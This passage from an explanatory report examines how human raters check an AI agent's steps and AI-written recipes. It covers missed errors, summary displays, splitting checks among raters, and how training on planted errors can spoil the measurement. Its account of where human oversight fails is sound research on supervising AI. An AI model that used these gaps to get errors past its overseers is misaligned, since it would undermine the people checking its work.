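Showing raters every step of a procedure doesn't guarantee that they will check each one. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 people, using an AI agent that browses the web and lists its actions. People found the full list tiring and missed small mistakes that changed the result. Ten of the 12 attempts to work out the savings from an aquarium's annual passes ended with a wrong answer. The researchers also tried three summaries of the agent's process, and people found the fewest errors with the one presented as a flowchart. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had been reasonable.

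The most successful summary listed what the task required and what the agent had assumed, much like the questions about a plan's assumptions in the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues. People found errors faster with a new display built around this idea, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. The study had 12 people, so a moderate gain in accuracy could easily have gone undetected.

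Asking for a separate verdict on every step would at least prevent raters from skipping any. It would also give them more chances to object by mistake, so the employer would need to confirm objections before acting on them.

Raters miss more errors in a long text because they don't have time to check every detail, so dividing the text among them should help. In the earlier procedure with 40 details, a rater has time to check ten and notices 80% of the errors in them. If four raters each choose ten details at random, at least one of them will catch a given error 59% of the time, because they check some details more than once and others not at all. If each takes a different quarter, they will catch it 80% of the time. They make 40 checks either way, so the number of false alarms should be about the same.

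The gain disappears for contradictions between distant steps, such as a wrong amount of "remaining" flour, because no rater sees both steps. Someone still has to read the whole procedure and check that the quantities add up. The closest experimental evidence is a study by di Biase and colleagues, in which reviewers raised fewer false alarms when a program change came in two parts but did not find more defects.

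### Practice, feedback and a spoiled test

Raters can improve with practice. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters for a later round, individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Practice may not explain the whole rise, because different people from the pool may have taken part, and weaker raters may have dropped out. In the later round, the search results and quotations no longer helped, and showing raters the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were working alone. An employer who introduces help for raters therefore has to keep testing whether it still works.

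Raters could get feedback after each missed error, as airport screeners already do, but it may not speed up their learning. In the studies described earlier, feedback helped students find a T but not an O, and training journal reviewers brought no overall improvement. Feedback on planted errors in recipes might work better because it can explain a rule, such as the baker's percentage, that a rater can apply to other recipes.

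Training raters on planted errors can spoil the test, because raters may learn what the planted errors have in common without getting better at finding natural ones. For example, if a language model tends to justify the quantities it plants, as in "which comes to 17 g", raters may learn to distrust any sentence that explains a calculation.

The correction would then underestimate how many approved recipes are flawed. Suppose training raises the detection rate for planted errors from 60% to 80%, but raters still catch 60% of the AI's natural errors and approve 75% of its recipes. The employer's estimate of the share of approved recipes that are flawed falls from 16% to 6%, although the recipes and approvals have not changed. Rewarding raters for their scores on planted errors would make this underestimate more likely.

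Using separate errors for training and testing is a partial solution. It works better if the test includes kinds of error that weren't in the training and a different language model writes the test errors, so that raters can't rely on familiar wording. Experts can also check a sample of ordinary recipes for natural errors before and after the training.

Comparing approval rates before and after the training is an easier check. If 70% of the recipes are correct and raters start catching 80% of the natural errors, with false alarms still at 10%, they will approve 69% of recipes instead of 75%. A drop of that size would be clear in a sample of 1,000 recipes from before the training and 1,000 from after it, provided the AI hasn't changed. If the approval rate stays at 75% while the test score rises, the raters have probably learned to spot planted errors without getting better at catching natural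 ones. A drop could also mean that they have become more suspicious of all recipes, so an expert should look at some of the extra recipes they reject.
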